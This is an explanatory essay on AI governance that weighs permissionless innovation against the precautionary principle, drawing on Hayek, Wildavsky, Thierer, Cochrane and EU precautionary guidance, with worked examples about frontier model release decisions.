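# Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle as defaults for AI governance

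## What a default decides when the evidence is uncertain

Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle are defaults, meaning rules about what the law allows or forbids while the evidence about a technology's effects is uncertain. Under permissionless innovation, people may build and release a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Under the precautionary principle, a serious threat can justify restrictions before anyone has proved it, and stricter versions require the developer to show first that the technology is safe. The precautionary principle developed in environmental law and permissionless innovation in internet policy, and people now invoke both in debates over artificial intelligence (AI).

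Suppose a company has finished training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, and wants to start selling it next month. Its staff have spent weeks testing whether the model would help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, and found nothing alarming. Outside researchers reply that the tests covered a small part of what millions of users will try, though they cannot point to a harm either. Nobody can show that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

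When the evidence about an AI model's risks is uncertain, a company may still sell the model unless a statute requires a licence first. A legislature that waits to learn more has therefore still decided whether companies may sell in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the histories of the internet, consumer products and energy, where policymaking "must often occur under uncertainty".

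### The four parts of a default

A default has four parts, whether or not anybody writes them down. The trigger determines which models come under scrutiny. A law might cover every new model, only those trained with more than a set amount of computing, or only those against which someone has brought evidence of a threat. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and that party loses if the evidence remains undecided. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before it changes what the law allows, and it can range from a plausible suspicion to near certainty. The interim rule determines what the company may do with the model while the question is open. The company might be free to sell it to everyone, or only to a few hundred vetted customers, or it might have to keep the model on its own machines.

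These parts can vary separately. The burden of proof gets most of the attention, but it decides less than it seems to. If the law puts the burden on the developer but asks only for a signed report of tests the company has already run, the model goes on sale on schedule. If a regulator bears the burden but needs only a plausible suspicion to keep the model off the market until someone dispels that suspicion, the developer may still lose a year.

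The burden of proof affects who looks for evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports an argument by Arcuri that a developer who must show that its product is safe has a reason to study it, while a developer whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may deliberately avoid finding out. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument about AI, that the developer should carry the burden because it should understand the threat before it puts a product on the market. In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More objects that once the burden has moved to the innovator, activists can block a technology without producing evidence of their own or answering for the results.

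Legislators also choose when a rule applies. Before-the-fact rules, such as approvals and compulsory tests, apply before a product is released. After-the-fact rules, such as liability (the duty to pay for damage) and recall, apply once harm has occurred. A country can use both for the same product, as most do for medicines, so a preference for one kind is again a matter of degree.

### Two ways of being wrong

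When the evidence about an AI model is uncertain, regulators can make two kinds of mistake. They can restrict a model that would have been harmless or beneficial (a false positive), or allow the release of one that turns out to be harmful (a false negative). For a given body of evidence, a rule that produces fewer errors of one kind generally produces more of the other. For example, antivirus software strict enough to catch every virus will also quarantine some harmless files.

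A little arithmetic shows how the two errors bear on the standard of proof. Let $p$ be the probability that the technology is harmful, $M$ the cost of a missed danger and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Allowing the technology costs $pM$ on average, and restricting it costs $(1-p)F$. Restriction is the cheaper course when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, restriction is justified when the chance of harm exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true. So two people who interpret the same test results in the same way can still disagree about the release because they weigh the two errors differently.

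John Snow's intervention in London's cholera epidemic of 1854, which the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) recounts, is near one end of that scale. Virtually all of the 83 people who had died around Golden Square in the first days of the outbreak had drawn water from one pump in Broad Street. Snow, a physician, asked the authorities to disable the pump, and they removed its handle the next day. The evidence was well short of proof. Most medical opinion held that cholera travelled through the air, and Robert Koch did not announce the responsible bacterium until 1884. But if Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would have done little more than annoy the neighbourhood. A frontier model is a harder case, because $F$ includes every useful thing that people would have done with it during the delay, and estimates of $M$ range from trivial to catastrophic.

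The formula also needs a value for $p$, which nobody has in the opening case. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known, *uncertainty* when only the possible outcomes are known, and *ignorance* when even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Defaults matter most under uncertainty and ignorance, where no one can calculate the right decision.

Each camp believes the other overlooks errors that are hard to see. Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) borrows the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between seen and unseen effects to argue that nobody misses the products a ban prevents, because they never existed. The European Environment Agency makes nearly the opposite point, that the costs of prevention are usually "tangible, clearly allocated and often short term", while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and arrive later. Each can be right about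 different cases. If a drug never reaches the market, nobody can identify the patients it would have helped, and the people harmed by asbestos can't be identified until several decades after they were exposed.

Recognising a false alarm in hindsight also requires a definition. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner count a case only if regulators imposed a measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. A harmless product therefore does not count if scientists stop studying it after regulators restrict it.

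### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has done the most to turn permissionless innovation into a doctrine. His 2014 book argues that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". Under this rule, an invention should go ahead unless someone can make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and society can deal with any problems later. The burden of proof rests on whoever wants to restrict it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the doctrine in legal terms as "a jurisprudential allocation of burdens" and denies that it is hostile to law as such.

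Thierer (2017), in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, supports this allocation by arguing that innovation is the most important determinant of long-run human well-being and that people learn by trial and error (an idea with roots in the economist Friedrich Hayek). He concludes that restrictions should be a last resort, rest on evidence of concrete harm, and usually apply after the fact. He is less consistent about how much proof is needed than about who must provide it. The "compelling case" in the definition can be about future harm, but elsewhere in the book he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". Read literally, the second standard would rule out almost any before-the-fact rule for a technology without a close precedent, because a technology can cause actual harm only once it is used.

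*Law Proofing the Future* credits Thierer with coining the phrase "permissionless innovation", but he says he didn't coin it and couldn't find out who used it first. People sometimes attribute it to Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and rear admiral in the US Navy, who said "It's easier to ask forgiveness than it is to get permission". Thierer found no sign that she used the phrase itself or had technology law particularly in mind. The idea took hold among internet engineers, who had built a network on which anyone could launch a new service without asking its operators. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, credits this openness for the network's economic benefits. The Internet Society's *Permissionless Innovation* describes the idea as "openness, not anarchy", meaning that newcomers don't have to justify a technology by the standards of existing businesses.

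The internet was closed to commerce until 1989, by Thierer's account, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that commercial email on its predecessor, the ARPAnet, was illegal. In the mid-1990s, Congress and the Clinton administration let most online services operate without prior approval. Thierer himself extended that rule from the internet to drones, driverless cars and other physical technologies, and later to AI.

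Two other principles resemble permissionless innovation. The first is More's proactionary principle, which came out of a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to human improvement through technology. It also puts the burden on those who propose restrictions. It allows restriction only where a possible impact has both significant probability and severity, and it requires decision makers to count the opportunities lost. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a revised version, also requires them to revisit each decision after conditions may have changed. The second is the innovation principle. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) quotes two analysts at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who describe it as the view that most innovations are beneficial and pose little risk, so government should encourage them.

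### The precautionary principle in three strengths

The precautionary principle began as West German environmental policy. Forests were dying in the 1970s, and scientists and officials suspected air pollution before they could prove it was the cause. Their *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle") entered the Clean Air Act of 1974, and the federal government's 1976 environmental report made it a guiding principle, according to the German Environment Agency's *Precautionary principle* (2021). The German version already had limits. A 1985 report on the act called for research to detect hazards early and for measures whose costs were not out of proportion to their likely benefits.

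As the precautionary principle spread through treaties and declarations, weak and strong versions emerged. The weak version appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that when an activity threatens to do serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. This wording does not require a government to act or mention the burden of proof.

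A stronger form of the precautionary principle came from 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists who met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and printed their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the activity's proponent, not the public, bears the burden of proof. The statement does not specify how much proof the proponent must provide.

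The strongest form of the precautionary principle fills that gap with the highest possible standard. More, a critic of the principle, cites a version, without giving a source, that would permit no new technology "unless we can scientifically prove that no harm to health or environment will result". The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes close to this. As quoted in the legal scholar Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), it holds that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* notes that any such demand requires proof of a negative, which nobody can supply.

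Set out by the four parts, the formulations look like this:

| Formulation | Trigger | Burden of proof | Standard of proof | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation (Thierer) | Claim of serious harm to society | Those who want to restrict | A compelling case | Build and release |
| Proactionary principle (More) | Impact both probable and severe | Those who want to restrict | Available science | Proceed |
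| Rio Declaration | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Unstated | Less than full certainty | Cost-effective measures need not wait |
| Wingspread Statement | Any threat to health or environment | The proponent | Unstated | Precautionary measures of some kind |
| Proof of no harm | Any new technology | Whoever wants to proceed | Scientific proof | Nothing goes ahead |

### Why the slogans mislead

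Advocates of permissionless innovation often say that a technology should be innocent until proven guilty, and that precaution reverses this. The R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* makes both claims. But a criminal court judges a past act and convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator has to judge what a product will do, and the compelling case Thierer requires is a lower standard of proof. He also accepts precaution as the right default for some grave harms, such as those from autonomous weapons, and he wants courts, recall powers and consumer protection law to stay in place. He says many people who use the term "permissionless innovation" mean something like "don't rush to regulate". "Guilty until proven innocent" does describe the version of the precautionary principle that requires proof of no harm, but not the Rio Declaration's version, which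 doesn't require developers to prove anything.

"Better safe than sorry" is also a poor summary of the precautionary principle, because it suggests that safety is free and that any doubt is a reason to stop. The Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures. Under German law, as the Umweltbundesamt describes it, the state needs plausible or serious indications of a risk before it acts, and only then must the party causing the risk refute them. The state can respond with a ban or a demand for more information. Even where the proponent carries the burden of proof, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that they must prove safety with absolute certainty. The usual idea is proof up to some threshold, and the dispute is over where to set it. The encyclopedia quotes a general formula from the economist Alan Randall, which says that if evidence stronger than *E*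 shows a threat more serious than *T*, we should apply a remedy more potent than *R*. The formula doesn't fix these values, so a cautious regulator and a permissive one could both accept it and choose different ones.

The rival documents share some procedure. Wingspread requires an open process that includes the affected parties and examines all the alternatives, "including no action", and the 2005 version of the proactionary principle calls for the same. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who favour precautionary language, reject the choice between innovation and regulation as false. Thierer, on the opposite side, concedes that precaution "is not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest".

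A disagreement of degree remains. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) ask, "How much knowledge do we require about unintended consequences prior to taking action?" They expect the answer to depend on what a person stands to gain or lose. In their example of fossil fuel extraction, the companies collect the gains and bear only part of the contamination, so they benefit from acting soon, while the people who drink the local water do better by waiting until someone knows more.

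## The argument from dispersed knowledge

Defenders of permissionless innovation have a reason for putting the burden of proof on the regulator. They argue that nobody knows enough about a new technology to write good rules for it before people have used it. The argument goes back to Hayek, who developed it against central planning, and later writers extended it from prices to safety. It has five steps:

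1. The knowledge people need to use a technology well lies in small pieces with many different people, and no authority can collect it all.
2. Some of that knowledge does not exist yet. People create it by trying things.
3. People discover safeguards in the same way, so a rule that forbids trials also prevents them from discovering safeguards.
4. Rules written before release will therefore block some harmless products and still miss harms that nobody foresaw. The cost of the blocked products will stay out of sight.
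5. The law should therefore let a new technology go ahead, and legislators should write rules once they have some experience to base them on.

### Hayek's two knowledge problems

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". He was responding to Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of market socialism. In his examples, a shipper knows which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. Statisticians can't pass this knowledge on to a planner because they have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

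That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied that information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to a substitute, though hardly any of them need to know why it rose.

In the argument so far, the knowledge exists but is difficult to collect. Hayek added a second difficulty in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), which is that some facts would remain unknown if people did not compete to find them. Competition, like a race, is useful only when the result is not known in advance. He also thought that much of a person's usefulness comes from an ability to spot opportunities, which that person could not "recite in detail or report to a government agency".

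Hayek pointed out that if we don't know in advance what there is to discover, we can't check afterwards how much of it competition found. He wrote that we can verify only that societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that don't. His argument can therefore support a general presumption in favour of permissionless innovation, but it can't show that what people learn from the release of a particular product will outweigh the harm it does.

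Hayek wanted the presumption to be very broad. In *The Case for Freedom* (Foundation for Economic Education, 1960), he wrote that freedom granted only when people know beforehand that its effects will be beneficial "is not freedom". He imagined a society that banned every experiment that looked wasteful given current knowledge. Its members might eventually be able to predict the results of everything they did, but they would never learn anything new. He also wrote that the case for freedom would largely disappear if we knew how people would use it. An otherwise favorable Econlib article (2017) called that a bad overstatement, because there would be a strong case for freedom even if people knew exactly what they would do with it. Someone who defends permissionless innovation as a matter of rights therefore doesn't need the knowledge argument.

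### From prices to safety

Hayek was mostly concerned with what to produce and how. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, applied similar reasoning to danger. As Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* recounts, Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* opens with a choice between "trial and error, and trial without error". Under trial without error, nobody may try something until they can show that it won't cause harm.

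Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, call the corresponding strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation succeeds only if a regulator knows what the harm will be and how likely it is, and has a remedy that doesn't make things worse. They think this is often impossible. A resilient society instead builds up resources useful in almost any emergency, such as wealth, knowledge and working organisations, and uses them when something goes wrong. They cite a calculation by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. On this view, a safety rule that slows growth can leave people less safe.

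Similarly, if a government requires everyone to use the method experts currently consider safest, a safer one may go untried. Aaron Wildavsky argued that most improvements in medicine and product design came from trial and error (Contemporary Thinkers, *Aaron Wildavsky*).

Thierer applies the argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*. He objects that precautionary rules restrict products because of hypothetical problems that never develop, and miss problems that only experience reveals. He also argues that they interrupt what he calls the learning curve, the process by which firms make mistakes, improve their designs and lower their costs.

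The economist John Cochrane illustrates the argument with aeroplanes in an essay for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), which Sooran quotes at length in *Cochrane's Law*. Cochrane thinks a safety regulator in 1910 could not have written the rule book that now governs the Boeing 737 "without killing air travel in the process". The rules came out of decades of flying, and he expects AI to follow the same path. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, he adds that Orville Wright didn't need a regulator to tell him where to put the flaps.

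Cochrane is surely right that nobody could have written the 737's rule book in 1910, but a regulator could have started with a few rules and added to them. Aviation is also now heavily regulated, and a new type of airliner needs official certification before it carries passengers. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom the blog post *The Truth About Airplane Safety* quotes, attributes the survival of everyone aboard two airliners in recent accidents partly to "miracles of regulation, training, expertise". The history of flight therefore supports the claim that good rules need experience, but it doesn't show how much experience is enough, or whether rules imposed in advance are a mistake once people have it.

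### Ignorance of benefits and ignorance of harms

In *We can't regulate if we don't know*, the Adam Smith Institute argues that nobody knows what AI will be useful for or what might go wrong with it, so nobody can weigh the risks against the benefits. It concludes that the state should only enforce its existing general rules, such as those against killing, poisoning and libel.

This conclusion doesn't follow from ignorance alone. If nobody can estimate how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do, leaving a technology alone has no more support than stopping it. The institute's argument also depends on the claim that people learn from trials but not from bans. That is often true, but a trial doesn't have to be a public release. Thierer quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly on how people evaluate a technology by using it, and Kelly's list of ways to do this starts with laboratory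 tests, prototypes and pilot programmes. A cautious regulator could ask for all of those before a product went on sale.

People can also know much more about a harm than about the benefits. A chemist can establish that a gas is toxic without knowing what industry will use it for. Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), helps to explain why. It contrasts the physical sciences, where a few variables often explain what happens, with markets and societies, where outcomes depend on particular facts about many people. Hayek compared the second kind of problem to a ball game between well-matched teams. Someone who knows the rules can say what sort of thing will happen, but can't say who will win without knowing the state of every player's heart, lungs and attention. Hayek had already conceded in 1945 that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific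 knowledge. He added that somebody still has to choose the experts, and that scientific knowledge is only a small part of what a society uses.

The argument is therefore much stronger against some AI rules than others. Predicting how AI will affect employment or elections is like predicting the ball game, and we should be wary of a regulator who claims to know. Whether a frontier model gives correct instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen is more like the question about the gas, because biologists can test the instructions without predicting how society will change. Cochrane's 2024 essay is mainly about society and democracy, and his evidence is that nobody foresaw the social consequences of movable type or the steam engine. That evidence has little bearing on whether a test can find a specific technical hazard.

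A defender can reply that the damage still depends on people. Correct instructions cause an outbreak only if somebody with the skill and equipment follows them, and the size of the outbreak depends on how doctors and health authorities respond. Bronwyn Howell says in *Regulating AI*, an American Enterprise Institute interview, that no one knows in advance quite what the harms will be. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of the damage but a weaker reason to ignore the test result, since a regulator can decide that a hazard is serious without knowing how many people it would kill.

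Thierer objects that precautionary rules miss unforeseen harms. A list of compulsory tests will miss a harm that nobody thought of, but so will a law that requires no tests. His objection is a good reason to keep liability and recall powers alongside precautionary rules. It counts against the tests themselves only if they use up money or attention that would otherwise have gone into finding the unforeseen harm.

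The argument also doesn't apply to a rule that stops a whole class of products, because such a rule needs no list of harms. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agrees with Cochrane that governments would probably regulate AI badly, and therefore favours an international pause on AI development, which would require less technical competence from officials than detailed regulation. Government ignorance can thus be used to argue for a pause as well as for permissionless innovation. Hayek would answer that a pause ends the process by which people learn. That is a real drawback, but it still has to be weighed against the danger from AI. Cochrane also doubts that an American slowdown would slow China, but that objection is unrelated to dispersed knowledge.

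### Prices and people outside the sale

Hayek's tin users do the right thing because the price reflects what tin is worth to everyone else who wants it. But the price reflects only what tin is worth to the people who buy and sell it. If a smelter poisons a river, the people downstream may know exactly what is wrong with the water, but their knowledge doesn't affect the price of tin unless the law makes the smelter pay for the damage.

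The same can happen with software. Suppose an AI tool is worth \$30 a month to a customer, costs the company \$12 to provide and sells for \$20. The customer and the company gain \$18 between them. Suppose also that the tool makes fraud easier, costing strangers an average of \$25 per subscription. Each sale now leaves society \$7 worse off, but the price is still \$20. If the company had to cover the strangers' losses, each subscription would cost it \$37, more than the customer would pay, and it would stop selling the tool or find a way to make it safer.

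Competition may even make this worse, because a firm that spends money protecting strangers has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Customers will pay for a safer product when they are the ones in danger, but they have much less reason to pay for a stranger's safety.

Defenders of permissionless innovation accept that such cases exist. Thierer relies on lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law to deal with them. Liability does make the company bear its victims' losses, if they can identify the company and it has enough money to pay. In the Cato podcast, Cochrane says that anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail too. Harm to third parties is a textbook market failure, so it can pass his test. He and his opponents disagree about whether anyone can document the failure before the harm happens,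 and he says nobody has done so for AI.

Hayek gave a second defence in his 1968 lecture. He proposed comparing the market with the available alternatives, including one where only firms with official permission may produce a good, because he thought it unfair to compare it with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. That standard is reasonable, and it applies to both sides. A market that doesn't account for strangers' losses may still do better than a bad regulator. Whether it does depends on the size of the losses and the quality of the regulator, and neither can be worked out from Hayek's theory of prices.

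### Knowledge that a few companies hold

Knowledge about frontier models is less dispersed than the knowledge of Hayek's shippers and estate agents, who each knew a little. A small number of companies train these models, and each has its own records of what went into the training, which safety tests the models failed and what went wrong when customers started using them. A regulator may lack this knowledge, but each company already holds its share in one place, and a law could require the company to hand it over.

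In that situation, the regulator's ignorance is a better argument for compulsory disclosure than for leaving the company alone. It could also justify placing the burden of proof on the company, which can produce the evidence most easily. Hayek gives no special standing to knowledge held in this way. In 1945 he called handing economic planning to organised industries, "or, in other words, monopoly", a halfway house that few people like when they see it. In 1960 he wrote that he objected to exclusive and privileged organisations, which use coercion to stop others from trying to do better. Being large does not make a private company a planning authority, and AI companies compete with one another. Still, Hayek's case for competition depends on many people being able to try different things. This is a reason to worry both about rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow and about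 an industry with very few companies.

The defenders have two good replies. The first is that the laboratories know a lot about their models but much less about what people will do with them. Cochrane says that AI developers may know where the technology is heading in the next six months to a year, but have no special insight into whether his car repair shop's AI assistant will work out. Knowledge about uses, including the harm they cause, remains dispersed in the way Hayek described. A nurse may be the first to notice that a hospital's AI system gives bad advice about a particular drug, and no disclosure law aimed at the developer would reveal that before release.

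The other reply is that a regulator who knows less than the industry has to learn from it. Brookings' *Airlines are safer than ever* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration knows much less about aircraft technology and airline operations than the airlines do. Cochrane says bankers, who understand banking better than their regulators, ask for rules that end up helping banks, and he suspects AI companies want protection from new competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. Compulsory disclosure reduces the danger because officials no longer depend on what a company chooses to tell them, but they still need enough expertise to interpret what they receive.

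### Errors that people survive

People can learn from an accident only if someone notices the harm and traces it to its cause while there is still time to change the design. Early aviation met these conditions well, since a crash was hard to miss, it killed a handful of people, and the next builder could do something different. By the time the first victims of asbestos fell ill, many more people had breathed the fibres, so it met the conditions poorly. If an accident destroyed the society it happened in, nobody would be left to learn from it.

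In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined an environment so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People there, they wrote, "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Ten years later, in *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and claimed only that resilience is usually the better strategy. Thierer also makes an exception for grave harms. Hayek was less explicit. He acknowledged in 1960 that freedom carries the possibility of "serious failure or relapse even for the majority", and promised a high probability of a net gain. A probable net gain is a good reason to keep taking risks, but a much weaker one if a single loss could be ruinous.

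Cochrane answers that "There has always been time to learn". This is fairly strong evidence about looms, cars and aircraft, because their accidents were frequent and limited and people had many chances to correct the designs. It is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because everyone who looks back over the history of technology belongs to a civilisation that survived it. They would find no civilisation-ending catastrophe in their past whether the danger had been negligible or they had been lucky.

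In April 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky denied in *Trial Without Error* (1979) that the breakdown refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". Accidents show that risk is part of life, he wrote. In later work, he concluded from this that if officials spend heavily to prevent the wrong catastrophe, society has less money and knowledge left for the one that happens.

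This argument is persuasive when people fear a danger they can't describe, because general resources are then the only way to prepare. It weakens as the danger becomes more specific. Once biologists can say which capability worries them and how to test for it, they know at least part of what anticipation requires. They still need evidence about the particular case to judge whether any remedy would do less harm than the danger.

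### From ignorance to revisable rules

Some writers conclude from the knowledge argument that governments should leave AI alone entirely. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026) asks whether government can regulate AI effectively and replies, "The answer is no." It argues that regulators, federal or state, don't know enough to determine what AI should become, and that even if they did, politics would gradually turn limited oversight into expansive control. Cochrane reasons in much the same way in the conclusion of his 2024 essay, which the Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reproduces. He writes that if social relations are complex and the consequences of disrupting them are unforeseen, the regulatory state can't do anything about it. Eugene Volokh, who posted the extract, says he is somewhat more worried than Cochrane.

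The centre's first reason concerns deciding what AI should become, which most AI rules don't involve. A regulator who forbids the sale of a model that helps people make pathogens isn't deciding that, just as a rule against lead in paint doesn't determine what people should paint. If regulators had to understand an industry's whole future before they could regulate any of it effectively, no government could have regulated aircraft or medicines effectively. The second reason is stronger, but it is a prediction about politics, and someone could accept it while believing that officials know a great deal.

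Lynne Kiesling, an economist, and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, a law professor, also start from Hayek and arrive somewhere else. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* (2026), they separate his two knowledge problems. US agencies already have a partial remedy for dispersed knowledge, because the law makes them publish proposed rules and invite comments from the people affected. Comments can't supply knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as how firms will adapt to the rule or what they'll invent next. Kiesling and Lee infer that agencies should still act, since the certainty they might wait for will never arrive, but should write their rules so that they can change them. They list seven devices for doing this:

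- Under retrospective review, an agency goes back to an existing rule and compares its results with what the agency expected.
- A sunset provision makes a rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it.
- The real-options approach treats the adoption of a rule as an investment that officials can delay, so they count the value of waiting for better information.
- In regulatory sandboxes and pilot programmes, firms or officials try something on a small scale before a general rule applies.
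- A contingent-effectiveness clause brings a rule into force only if a specified condition occurs.
- A costly opt-out lets a firm escape a rule if it accepts some burden in exchange, which tells the agency how much the rule really costs that firm.
- Stock-market-based rulemaking uses share prices as evidence about a rule's effects.

They group these into after-the-fact evaluation, experiments, and design features that preserve flexibility. They also argue that revisable rules are more democratic, because unelected officials write most regulations and earn legitimacy by staying open to correction, whether or not they get a rule right the first time.

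The main example is electric vehicle charging. California divides the work between utilities and private operators. Florida let utilities build charging networks at their customers' expense, then reversed course by statute in 2024 because of concerns about competition. Texas generally bars utilities from owning public chargers. Each state can watch the other two and copy what works.

The example fits the theory well, but it may be an unusually favorable case. If Florida chooses a bad charging policy, Floridians bear most of the consequences and the legislature can change it. A dangerous AI model released under one state's lenient rules can hurt people in every other state, and amending those rules later won't repair the damage unless it is reversible.

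Agencies may also fail to revise their rules. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once. He uses the figures to argue against precautionary rules, but they are also a reason to prefer sunset provisions to promises of review. When a rule expires automatically, those who want to keep it have to act. A legislature could also put a sunset provision in a permissive rule, for example by exempting a technology from licensing for three years and then requiring a new decision. Kiesling and Lee's reasoning gives no grounds for preferring either default as the starting point.

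### Whether powerful AI weakens Hayek's premise

If knowledge is hard to centralise because people can't write it down or process it all, then AI might make centralisation easier. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, study this possibility with a model of property rights, meaning who should control which assets and decisions. They identify two ways powerful AI can have this effect: it can codify local knowledge that was tacit and inseparable from the person who had it, and it can process far more data than a human manager could. For example, a mechanic may know from the sound of a machine that it's about to fail. Once an AI system has learned to recognise that sound, the company can decide on repairs at headquarters.

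Both channels reduce the advantage of leaving decisions to the person on the spot, especially where several assets are worth more under joint control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also describe conditions that can favour decentralisation, and warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power and give people less reason to invest in their own skills.

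The usual reply is that Hayek's problem was about obtaining knowledge, not computing with it. Minton argues in *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* that people generate much economic knowledge by making exchanges in which they have something at stake, so a planner who replaced those exchanges would lose its source. People would also try to game the planning system. Hayek's Nobel lecture supports the distinction. He thought modern computers could easily enough work out a prediction from a theory and the relevant facts, and that the real difficulty was establishing those facts.

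That reply answers the claim that more processing power is enough, but it doesn't rule out the codifying channel, because a system that learns what the mechanic knows is helping to ascertain the facts. Minton concedes that the appeal to tacit knowledge may apply to fewer and fewer domains as algorithms take them over. Hayek's second problem holds up better. No system can collect the results of an experiment that nobody has run, though it might suggest which experiments are worth running and make some of them cheaper.

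Whether a regulator can use this knowledge depends largely on who owns the system. Predictions of larger firms and more concentrated industries suggest that companies will own much of the newly codified knowledge. Even an agency with excellent AI would need access to their data before it could use that knowledge to judge a product.

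## How precautionary rules work and whether they contradict themselves

A regulator who can't tell whether a product is dangerous still has to decide what to do about it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) contains guidelines for European Union (EU) officials in that position. The Commission, the EU's executive, wrote them for food, health and the environment. It wanted to defend precaution to Europe's trading partners and to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism.

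### From a scientific evaluation to a provisional measure

The procedure starts with a scientific evaluation, in which scientists identify the hazard, work out how its effects vary with the dose, estimate how many people will come into contact with it, and use these findings to estimate the risk. For the frontier model in the opening example, biologists would find out whether the model gives useful help with making a pathogen and how much harm that pathogen could do. They would then estimate how many users have the skill and equipment to follow the instructions. The European Commission also asks scientists to say how uncertain they are at each stage.

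Scientists already allow for some uncertainty in their work. When toxicologists use animal experiments to set an acceptable daily intake for a chemical, they add a safety factor because people may be more sensitive than the animals. The Commission calls this a prudential approach and distinguishes it from the precautionary principle, which officials apply when the data are too poor for such adjustments. Data from AI tests are often that poor. For example, biologists have no accepted factor for converting a model's score on laboratory questions into the probability of an outbreak.

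Officials then decide whether to act. They need reasonable grounds for concern that the product would breach the level of protection the EU has chosen, and they have to consider what might happen if they did nothing. They don't need proof of cause and effect, and they may rely on a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible and reputable. In a 1998 case about the ban on British beef exports during the mad cow epidemic, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that the institutions needn't wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk "become fully apparent". The Commission calls the decision "eminently political", because science can't determine how much risk a society should accept, and it allows officials to decide to do nothing.

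If they do act, they can choose anything from funding research or warning the public to a total ban. The measure has to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and can't aim at zero risk, though the Commission grants that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Officials must treat comparable products alike and look for less restrictive alternatives that would protect people equally well. They must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, including things without a market price, such as whether the public will accept the measure.

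The measure is provisional but has no expiry date. It stays in force while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. The Commission follows the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires a country that restricts a product on incomplete evidence to look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable period. The Commission adds that a shortage of money does not justify delaying the research for long. But this is a weaker safeguard than a sunset provision, because a provisional measure can last indefinitely if nobody does the research.

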